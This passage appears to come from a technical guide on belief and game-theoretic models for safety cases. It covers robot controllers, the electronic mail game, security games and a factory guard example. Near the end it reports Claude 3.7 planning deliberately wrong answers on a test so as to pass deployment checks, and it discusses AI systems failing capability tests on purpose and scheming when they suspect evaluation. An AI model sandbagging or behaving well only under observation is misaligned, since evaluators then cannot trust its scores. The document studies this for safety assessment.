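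In the simulation, a human arm and a robot arm each reach for one of four objects, two mugs and two bottles. The simulated person prefers to reach for a different kind of object than the robot does. The person keeps a belief about the robot's goal, and changes their own goal if the robot's most likely goal is the same kind of object and they give it a probability above 30%.

| Controller | Collisions | Task completed | Average time |
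|---|---|---|---|
| Guards against all acts | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Predicts the person without using the robot's plan | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

Each figure comes from 1,000 trials, so the difference between 14 collisions and 19 could easily be due to chance. The time saving is clearer, but the simulated person was designed to give way. SLIDE had about the same collision rate with a stubborn person who never changed goals (1.8%), and twice the rate with one who always went for the robot's apparent goal (3.8%). No real people took part, so the study does not show how many would give way, or whether they would mind.

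### Sudden changes, misread observations and the fallback

A belief that has gone unchallenged for a long time can be slow to change. In the Segway example, if the rider stands still for one reading and then sets off at 8 m/s, the next reading raises the probability of a Segway from 12% to 98%. If the rider has stood still for ten readings, the probability takes four readings at 8 m/s to pass the 20% threshold. The update treats every reading as independent evidence, although ten readings of someone waiting at the kerb provide little more information than one. Fisac and colleagues' method of giving older observations less weight reduces this problem.

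In one simulated run, Hu and colleagues had the person suddenly change direction. The car started out 92% sure that the person would not cross the road. The person crossed most of the way and then turned back, which broke the inference hypothesis. The car adjusted in time and passed safely. With two of the other controllers, the car hit the person, and with the one that guarded against all types, it stopped and ran out of time. This is encouraging, but the controller that succeeded here failed in 36.4% of the larger set of trials with an adversary who broke the hypothesis.

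Sensor errors can mislead the car even if the person behaves consistently. Suppose a rider approaches at 3 m/s, a speed 2.7 times as likely for a rider as for a pedestrian. If the sensor reads 1 m/s instead, the reading favours a pedestrian by the same factor, and two such errors are enough for the car to dismiss the possibility of a Segway. *Deception Game* allows for bounded measurement noise in its equation, but Tian and colleagues assume that the robot senses both cars accurately. Fisac and colleagues tracked their walkers with a motion-capture system, which a robot would not have on the street.

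In *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, Paudel and Borquez (2026) address errors in a robot's estimate of the physical state. They include the estimate and its uncertainty in the reachability calculation, treat unexpected measurements as the moves of a bounded adversary, and enlarge the set of states to avoid as uncertainty grows. The states outside this set are safe with a chosen probability.

When beliefs turn out to be wrong, Tian and colleagues' monitor automatically returns the robot to worst-case control, and Pandya and colleagues suggest this as an improvement to SLIDE. This guarantees safety only if the robot is outside the full unsafe set when the worst-case controller takes over, but belief-based methods save time by letting the robot into parts of that set. If the car is 8 m from the crossing point when it detects that the person 5 m from its path is on a Segway, it is too late to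 stop, and no controller can guarantee that the car will avoid a rider who wants a collision.

The fallback is still useful because most people are not trying to collide, and an early warning may leave time to brake. For a safety case, the analyst should measure how long the robot takes to detect that its model is failing and compare this with the time it has left to act.

### Certification and hardware since 2025

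Recent work tries to provide evidence for learned controllers that the original theorem does not cover. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns test results into a limit on the failure rate. The tester draws N starting states at random from the supposed safe set, simulates each one and counts the failures, k. If

Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(N, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β,

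then the failure rate is at most ε, with confidence 1 − β. (Here ε and β are not the threshold and precision used above, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N.) For example, 299 runs without a failure are enough to claim a failure rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

A straightforward application treats every failure the same way, whether the controller was at fault or the robot misjudged the person. If the robot misjudges people only in certain situations, the tester may have to shrink the safe set everywhere to reach the target. Hu instead certifies and uses the controller only where the robot's inferences should be reliable, and obtains a much less restrictive controller in the pedestrian-or-Segway simulation. The guarantee no longer assumes perfect inference, but it assumes that real encounters resemble the simulated ones, so an opponent using a tactic the simulated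 adversary never learned could cause more failures than the limit allows.

Worst-case methods have also been tested on real machines. Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested one on a full-scale car close to the limit of its grip. The car stayed within its lateral bounds in every session, even when the driving was intended to work against the safety system. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes similar methods that keep a four-legged robot upright when people pull hard on it. These results support the reachability calculation, but neither task required the machine to infer what a person was going to do. The overview also cites results in which belief-based controllers behaved less cautiously in driving scenarios drawn from recorded traffic.

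### Simulated traffic with different depths of reasoning

Beliefs about other drivers also matter when engineers test a vehicle before it goes on the road. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Driver and Vehicle Interactions for Verification and Validation*, Li, Oyler and colleagues (2016) cite an estimate that an automated car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show it is as reliable as human drivers. They therefore built a simulated three-lane motorway for early testing and filled it with level-k drivers.

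A level-0 driver brakes for the car in front and never changes lanes. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a level-1 driver in level-0 traffic, then a level-2 driver in level-1 traffic. The drivers see only whether nearby cars are close, at a medium distance or far away, and whether the gaps are growing or shrinking.

Li and colleagues tested two existing control systems for automated cars. One plans for the worst that the two cars behind it might do, and the other compares 49 two-step plans on the assumption that all other cars keep their speed and lane. In traffic of only level-0 drivers, neither system let another car into the safety zone around its own. The researchers then used a mixture of 10% level-0, 60% level-1 and 30% level-2 drivers, with 10,000 runs of 200 seconds for each traffic density. In this traffic, both systems frequently let other cars into the safety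 zone. Many of these violations happened because two cars moved into the same lane at once, which cannot happen if the others never change lanes.

Tuning two of the second system's settings in the simulator reduced the share of runs with a violation from 31.8% to 27.5% in traffic of 20 cars. A violation means that another vehicle entered the safety zone, not necessarily that there was a crash. The mixture of levels came from a laboratory experiment on coordination games rather than from observations of drivers. The simulator is therefore better for comparing designs and finding dangerous situations than for predicting how often they will occur.

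*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the approach to junctions without traffic lights and to drivers with different styles. Level-k drivers are still used, and the survey *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a simulation of merging traffic that mixes several levels. Newer work, such as *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), calibrates the game empirically. An analyst who wants to use a simulated violation rate in a risk estimate needs to calibrate both the drivers' goals and their depth of reasoning in this way.

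## Checking the model and using it in a safety case

Even a well-calibrated belief model contains assumptions about things nobody can observe, especially what each party believes about the other's beliefs. Before a safety case relies on such a model, the analyst should find out which of these assumptions could change its conclusion, and whether the model predicts anything better than a simpler one.

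### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989) showed in *The Electronic Mail Game* that beliefs many levels up can determine what people do. The payoffs below come from the version in Strzalecki (2014), *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*.

Two generals decide separately whether to attack an enemy who is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the enemy is weak, a joint attack gives each general a payoff of 1, and a general who attacks alone gets −2. Attacking a strong enemy always gives −2, and not attacking gives 0. A general should therefore attack only if the chance of a joint attack on a weak enemy is above two thirds.

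Only General 1 learns how strong the enemy is. If the enemy is weak, General 1's computer automatically sends a message, General 2's computer confirms it, General 1's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability ε, say 10%. The generals then choose, and each knows only how many messages their own computer sent.

1. Suppose General 2 has received nothing. Either the enemy is strong or the first message got lost. The probability of a strong enemy is 1/(1 + ε), or 91%, so General 2 stays put.
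2. Suppose General 1 has sent one message and received no reply. Either the message got lost or the reply did. The message is the likelier culprit, with probability 1/(2 − ε), or 53%, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrived. If the message got lost, General 2 has received nothing and stays put. The chance of a joint attack is at most 47%, so General 1 stays put too.
3. Suppose General 2 has received one message, but no answer to the confirmation. There is a 53% chance that the confirmation got lost, which leaves General 1 in the position described in step 2. General 2 therefore stays put.

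The same argument applies after 20 messages or 2,000. Both generals know that the enemy is weak, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, but they never attack. If the enemy's weakness were common knowledge, a joint attack would be an equilibrium. A more reliable network would not help, because the probability in step 2 is above one half however small ε is.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

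Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, showed that distant beliefs can also push the generals the other way. In their example, a joint attack is worth 0.4 to each general, a lone attack costs 0.6, and half of all messages get lost. They compare two versions of the story, which differ only in what General 1 might have learned at the start instead:

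| The other possibility at the start | Joint attack | Lone attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking never pays | −0.4 | −1.4 | Nobody ever attacks |
| Attacking always pays | 1.2 | 0.2 | Everybody always attacks |

A general whose computer has sent or received 20 messages has ruled out the other possibility, knows that the other general has too, and so on through 20 levels. Even an analyst who could check all 20 levels would find the same beliefs in both versions, but the generals do opposite things in the two versions.

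Their theorem extends this to other games, assuming that every action is the best choice under some conceivable payoffs. An action is rationalizable if it fits common belief in rationality. For any party in a model with finitely many types, any of that party's rationalizable actions, and any number *k*, there is another belief hierarchy that is almost identical to the party's own for the first *k* levels but makes that action the only rationalizable one. It remains the only one after further small changes to the beliefs. A prediction therefore withstands small errors about beliefs only if it holds for every rationalizable action.

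In the version of the inspection game where the operator could also sleep, sleeping was not rationalizable, so the prediction that the operator will not sleep does not have this problem. But opening the guard and closing it were both rationalizable, so a forecast that the operator will close it depends on beliefs that the analyst may be unable to check.

The theorem makes many real cases look worse than they are. Penta (2013), in *On the structure of rationalizability for arbitrary spaces of uncertainty*, points out that the theorem's assumption about payoffs is often an unnecessarily demanding test, because it leaves out everything about payoffs that is common knowledge among the parties. At the factory, for instance, everyone knows that a crushed hand is bad.

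What counts as a small change also matters. In both versions of the generals' story, the other possibility had a probability of one half before anyone sent a message. Weinstein and Yildiz accept this because they compare only the beliefs people hold when they choose. If head office draws the purpose of each visit by lot, and everyone knows the odds, the analyst can require any alternative model to have nearly the same odds. Under that stricter test, some nearby model still leads to no attack, but none leads to an attack every time.

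### Does shallow reasoning solve the problem?

Rubinstein doubted that real generals would behave like this, since people do not reason by mathematical induction. Strzalecki worked out what happens if the generals reason only to a limited depth.

Suppose a level-0 general always attacks. A level-1 general who knows the enemy is weak then attacks too. A level-2 General 1 who has sent one message and received no reply thinks there is a 53% chance that General 2 has received nothing. In a plain level-k model, General 1 is sure that General 2 is at level 1 and would stay put without a message. The chance of a joint attack is then 47%, so General 1 stays put. But if General 1 thinks General 2 is equally likely to be at level 0 or level 1, the chance rises to 1 − 0.53 × 0.5, or 74%, and General 1 attacks.

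Strzalecki proves that if generals at high levels of reasoning assign enough probability to opponents at much lower levels, some fixed number of messages is enough for generals at every level to attack together. This still holds if some generals reason without limit, provided they make up less than a third of the total and know what share they make up. In a plain level-k model, no fixed number is enough for everyone, because the number needed keeps growing with the level of reasoning.

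Limited depth therefore does not solve the problem by itself, because the result also depends on how deeply the parties think others reason. Two copies of the same AI system would have good reason to expect each other to reason equally deeply, and that kind of belief can bring the problem back. The result also depends on what level-0 generals do, since nobody attacks if level-0 generals never attack.

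Strzalecki also describes an experiment, reported by Colin Camerer, in which people played a version of the game several times with changing partners. At first, everyone who saw six or more messages attacked. With practice, people required more messages before they would attack, until they required more than the experiment allowed. They may have learned to expect deeper reasoning from others, or begun to reason more deeply themselves. An analyst can assume shallow reasoning when predicting how people will respond to a new safeguard, but should be wary of that assumption once people have lived with the safeguard for a year.

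*Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* (Heifetz and Kets, 2018) relies on a much weaker assumption than shallow reasoning. Its players can reason without limit, as long as this is not quite common belief. Suppose two people can each invest in a project that is either good or bad. If it is good, investing pays 2 when both do it and 1 when only one does. If it is bad, investing costs 1 when both do it and 2 when only one does. Someone who puts the chance of a good project at 50% should invest only if the other will. If this person does not reason about the other at all, either choice makes sense, even if the 50% changes slightly. Either choice can also make sense for anyone who thinks they may be facing such a person, for anyone who thinks the other may believe they are facing one, and so on up the hierarchy of beliefs.

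In the models that Heifetz and Kets study, every strict equilibrium, in which each party would lose by deviating, survives small changes in beliefs. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends the result to cases where limited reasoning is only an extremely remote rumour. This means that such changes don't undermine a prediction that has independent support, such as years of both people investing. But the equilibrium in which nobody invests is just as robust, so the analyst still needs evidence of which one the parties are in.

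The analyst can also reduce the number of beliefs that matter by changing the game. If an inspector commits to a published random schedule, the operator needs to know only the odds of a guard check and has no reason to guess what the inspector expects. This works only if the operator believes the schedule and the inspector sticks to it.

### Predicting human attackers in security games

In a *security game*, a defender commits to how often to patrol each target, and an attacker observes the pattern before choosing where to strike. Economists call games in which one party commits first *Stackelberg games*. Researchers have tested several models of the attacker by asking people to take that role.

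A hypothetical example with one patrol and two airport terminals shows how the models differ. The attacker gains 3 from an undetected attack on terminal A and 6 from one on terminal B, and loses 3 if caught at either. The defender loses 1 from an undetected attack on A, 5 from one on B, and nothing if the patrol is there. If the patrol is at A 40% of the time and at B the rest, the attacker's expected gain is 0.6 at either terminal. Shifting a tiny share of the patrol's time from A to B makes A the better target, so a perfectly rational attacker goes to A and the defender's expected loss is about 0.6. But an attacker who makes a small mistake goes to B, where the defender's expected loss is about 2.

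| How the defender plans | Share of patrols at A | Loss if attacker is perfectly rational | Loss if attacker follows the logit rule, λ = 1 | Loss if attacker picks the worst target for the defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes perfect rationality | 40% | 0.60 | 1.30 | 2.00 |
| Limits the cost of the attacker's mistakes | 33% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 1.67 |
| Assumes the logit rule | 24% | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.20 |
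| Assumes the worst | 17% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

*Robust solutions to Stackelberg games* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2010) accounts for people's imperfect reasoning and limited observation. Its method, COBRA, allows for an attacker who chooses any target that is nearly the best. It also assumes that people who have seen little of the patrols lean towards believing that all targets get an equal share. In the example, an attacker whose estimate is halfway between the true 40% and an equal share thinks that A gets 45% and so prefers B. The defender then loses 2 instead of 0.6.

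A rival method, BRQR, finds the best schedule against an attacker who follows the logit rule, as in the third row of the table. A later method, MATCH, does not estimate how people choose. It limits the defender's extra loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss from it; the second row uses a multiple of 1. In the largest early comparison, 363 people played 8,823 games in 104 settings, and MATCH generally did at least as well as BRQR. This result seemed to show that defenders were better off without a detailed model of the attacker.

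Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, challenged this conclusion with a different model of the attacker. In their *subjective utility quantal response*, the attacker scores each target by a weighted sum of how often patrols cover it, the reward and the penalty, rather than multiplying gains by probabilities, and then chooses by the logit rule. The analyst estimates the weights from past choices. With illustrative weights of −8, 1 and 0.5, A's score under the first schedule is −8 × 0.4 + 3 − 1.5 = −1.7, while B's is −0.3. The attacker chooses B 80% of the time, although both targets have the same expected utility.

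Schedules based on this model did better than MATCH, and with enough data they also did better in a new, larger game. Nguyen and colleagues then recruited security intelligence experts, who played more rationally than the online workers in the main experiments. Against the experts, the schedules still beat those that assumed perfect rationality, and beat MATCH by a smaller margin.

Comparing these methods gives good evidence that a defender should not plan for a perfectly rational attacker. It gives weaker evidence for any particular alternative, since a simple bound on mistakes did better than one behavioural model but worse than the next. The experiments also specified the players' payoffs, which real defenders have to guess. The attacker in a standard security game has to attack some target, so the scores do not show whether a patrol would deter anyone.

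*Learning bounded rationality models of the adversary in repeated Stackelberg Security Games* criticises the earlier models for ignoring how attackers adapt after a success or failure. It also disputes the assumption that enough data from the first few rounds will produce a reliable model. If the data only cover rounds in which A gets between 35% and 45% of patrols, the defender can learn little from them about what people would do at 10%.

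### What deployments could show

Los Angeles International Airport has used a security-game system to schedule its security staff since 2007. US agencies have applied similar methods to air marshals and to coast guard patrols at several major ports, and researchers have proposed them for protecting wildlife from poachers. Use by an agency shows that its staff can work with the schedules, but it is much harder to establish whether the schedules prevent attacks.

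Suppose an airport would suffer one attack every 50 years on average, and new patrols halve that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is then 90% with the patrols and 82% without them, so a decade without an attack is hardly any evidence that they work. An attack-free record would have to last about 300 years before it was 20 times as likely with the patrols as without them. Airports and ports can learn sooner from teams who play the attacker and try to predict the patrols, though these teams may not have the same goals as real attackers.

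Poaching is common enough to provide real data, but rangers find snares only where they look. If poachers set 100 snares in each of two areas, and rangers find 40% in one and 10% in the other, the records show four times as many in the first area. A model trained on these records could lead the park to send even more rangers there, and the snares they find would seem to confirm the model. A park could test the model by sending equal patrols to areas with high and low predictions, without telling the rangers which is which.

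### Searching for beliefs that explain a surprise

When a prediction fails, the analyst has to work out what the parties could have believed. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) presents software that automates part of this search. The user supplies the real game and the surprising outcome. The software generates every subjective game that the user's constraints allow, then keeps those in which the outcome would have made sense. It uses *answer-set programming*, in which the programmer writes logical conditions and a solver finds every combination that meets them.

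Trencsenyi defines two tests for "made sense". The *strong* test is the hypergame Nash equilibrium described earlier. The *weak* test only requires each party's action to belong to some equilibrium of that party's own version of the game, even if the parties expect different outcomes.

In one demonstration, both players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate, although each would earn more by defecting. The software models players as selfish, altruistic, hostile or cooperative. Only altruistic and cooperative players would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit one. A player may have either of these two attitudes and may attribute either to the other player, which makes four possible subjective games for each player. Combining the two players' games gives 16 hypergames that explain the outcome equally well.

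All 16 explanations fit what has happened, but they lead to different predictions about what would happen next. Under Trencsenyi's rankings, an altruistic player would keep cooperating with someone who defects, while a cooperative player would defect in return. The search also leaves out explanations the user did not allow for, such as a mistake or a fear of revenge in a later game.

Another demonstration uses Bennett and Dando's study of the fall of France in 1940. The French thought the Germans could attack only the fortified Maginot Line or the north, but the Germans came through the Ardennes forest. The software finds only one German view that explains this attack, in which the French could only reinforce the north. This result matches Bennett and Dando's suggestion that the Germans had intelligence about French plans. But Trencsenyi fixed the French view and all the payoffs in advance,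 and more explanations might have fitted if there had been fewer constraints.

The software currently handles two players who each choose once, and beliefs up to the second level. It helps the analyst list explanations they might not have thought of, but choosing between them requires new evidence. An analyst can also enter a harmful outcome that hasn't happened yet and check whether anyone could come to hold the beliefs that would lead to it.

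### Where the model goes in a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. The scope includes the assumptions under which the case holds, and the arguments include how confident the developer is in each claim. In their sketch for an AI system, the objective is to keep the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below 1 in 10 million. The sketch also allows for a year of expected improvement in how people prompt the system and connect it to other software, and for some further training. Once changes exceed this allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

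A belief model needs a few additions because it makes assumptions about parties who may change their minds. Suppose the factory wants to avoid fitting the switch that stops the press when the guard opens. Running the press with the guard open all year carries a 1 in 200 chance of a crushed hand, and the target is 1 in 1,000, so the guard can be open for at most a fifth of the time. The factory proposes a sensor that records the guard on a random 70% of days and output on the rest. The factory publishes these odds but does not say on which days the sensor records the guard. The operators' payoffs are the same as in the first inspection table.

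| Part of the argument | What the factory writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | The chance of a crushed hand on this press is below 1 in 1,000 over the next year |
| Game | Each day the operator opens or closes the guard without knowing what the sensor will record |
| Assumption about each type | 80% of operators believe the published odds, 10% think the sensor never records the guard, and 10% act out of habit and open it 5% of the time. All but the last group follow the logit rule with λ = 3 |
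| Evidence | In an anonymous survey of 40 operators, 4 doubted that the sensor records the guard. Tests on a simulator support the value of λ |
| Observation that would defeat the claim | The guard is open on more than a fifth of the days when the sensor records it |
| Events that trigger a review | A new bonus for output, new operators, a change in the odds, or a rumour that the sensor is broken |

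For an operator who believes the odds, keeping the guard closed is worth 1.7 and opening it is worth 0.9, so the logit rule gives an 8.3% chance of opening it. Operators who doubt the sensor open the guard nearly every day. On average the guard is open 17% of the time, and the risk is 0.86 in 1,000, which meets the target.

Operators cannot tell which days the sensor records the guard, so those days, unlike days with announced inspections, are a fair sample of all days. The factory can therefore check the model against the sensor's log.

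### A reviewer's checklist

1. **Is the claim about harm?** It should name an event, a period and a limit, and say whether the limit applies to an average or to every case.
2. **Is a game necessary?** A failure rate or a worst-case bound may support the same claim with fewer assumptions.
3. **How did each party come by its beliefs?** The author should be able to say what the party saw or heard, including anything that could change its mind during a test.
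4. **Does another level of belief change the answer?** If so, the case should rest on the worst rationalizable action, or give evidence for the beliefs that rule it out.
5. **Where does each number come from?** The author should mark it as measured, elicited from experts or assumed.
6. **How wrong can each number be?** For every important input, the case should state the value at which the claim fails, and compare it with the uncertainty in the evidence.
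7. **Has the model predicted anything?** The author should have written down a forecast before seeing the result, and compared it with the forecast of a simpler model.
8. **Would anyone notice a defeating observation?** Somebody has to collect the data and have the authority to act on them.
9. **Would publishing the case change the parties' behaviour?** If so, the estimate should describe behaviour after publication.

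Kovařík and colleagues reproduce an example of Claude 3.7 reasoning about the purpose of a test. In its written reasoning, the model first treated a biology test as a check on whether it was safe to deploy, and planned some wrong answers so that a high score would not prevent deployment. It then concluded that the test was about ethical behaviour and answered correctly, so an evaluator who saw only the answers would have found nothing unusual.

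Kovařík and colleagues also describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing, then rejected them after a software update that the company had programmed to take effect several months later. A month of monitoring after the update would have missed the change. In another of their examples, researchers tried to stop simulated organisms from reproducing quickly by testing their rate of reproduction, and the organisms evolved to reproduce slowly only during the tests. A reviewer should therefore not rule out strategic behaviour merely because a party cannot plan.

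### Reviewing the press case

With this checklist, a reviewer would find three problems in the factory's case.

The claim is about the average risk, but an operator who doubts the sensor runs a risk of about 5 in 1,000 over a full year, five times the target. The factory has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for one operator in ten.

The survey is too small to support the claim. With the factory's other assumptions, the claim fails if more than 13% of operators doubt the sensor. Finding 4 doubters among 40 operators is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of up to 21%, and at that share the risk is about 1.4 in 1,000. Some doubters may also have kept quiet. Recording the guard on 90% of days would raise the 13% limit only to 19%, because doubters ignore the odds of being recorded. The factory would do better to show operators what the sensor has recorded.

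The claim fails if λ is below about 2.5, and at λ = 1 the guard is open 34% of the time. Operators may choose less carefully at the end of a night shift than on a simulator, so the tests support the assumption only for conditions like those in the tests.

The reviewer should reject the claim as it stands. The factory could collect better evidence while the press runs with a temporary switch, or make the switch permanent. With a permanent switch that operators cannot defeat, the factory no longer needs a model of what they believe.

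### How this compares with AI developers' practice

The sketch by Buhl and colleagues follows AI developers' safety policies in relying on an *inability argument*, which is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Tests of dangerous capabilities provide the evidence. The argument bounds the worst case, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the system is to try. The system's beliefs still affect the evidence, because the system may fail the tests on purpose to look harmless.

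Inability arguments stop working as systems become more capable. Buhl and colleagues expect developers to argue instead that their safeguards are effective, or that a system will not use its capabilities to cause a catastrophe. The argument about safeguards requires a model of anyone who might try to get around them, including the system itself. The other argument requires an estimate of the probability that the system has harmful goals and behaves well only when it suspects a test.

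Anthropic and OpenAI's 2025 and 2026 measurements of evaluation awareness provide some of the evidence for such a model, but they are not a prior over types. OpenAI's experiment on its models' beliefs about the purpose of a safety test comes closer to a belief model, because it links a particular belief to a change in behaviour.

Kovařík and colleagues state a prior for their imaginary coding assistant only as an illustration. They recommend simple models mainly because writing the assumptions down makes unrealistic ones easier to notice. A developer that does not yet have a defensible prior could still use a model to make its assumptions explicit, by reporting the largest probability that the system is scheming at which its safety claim would still hold.
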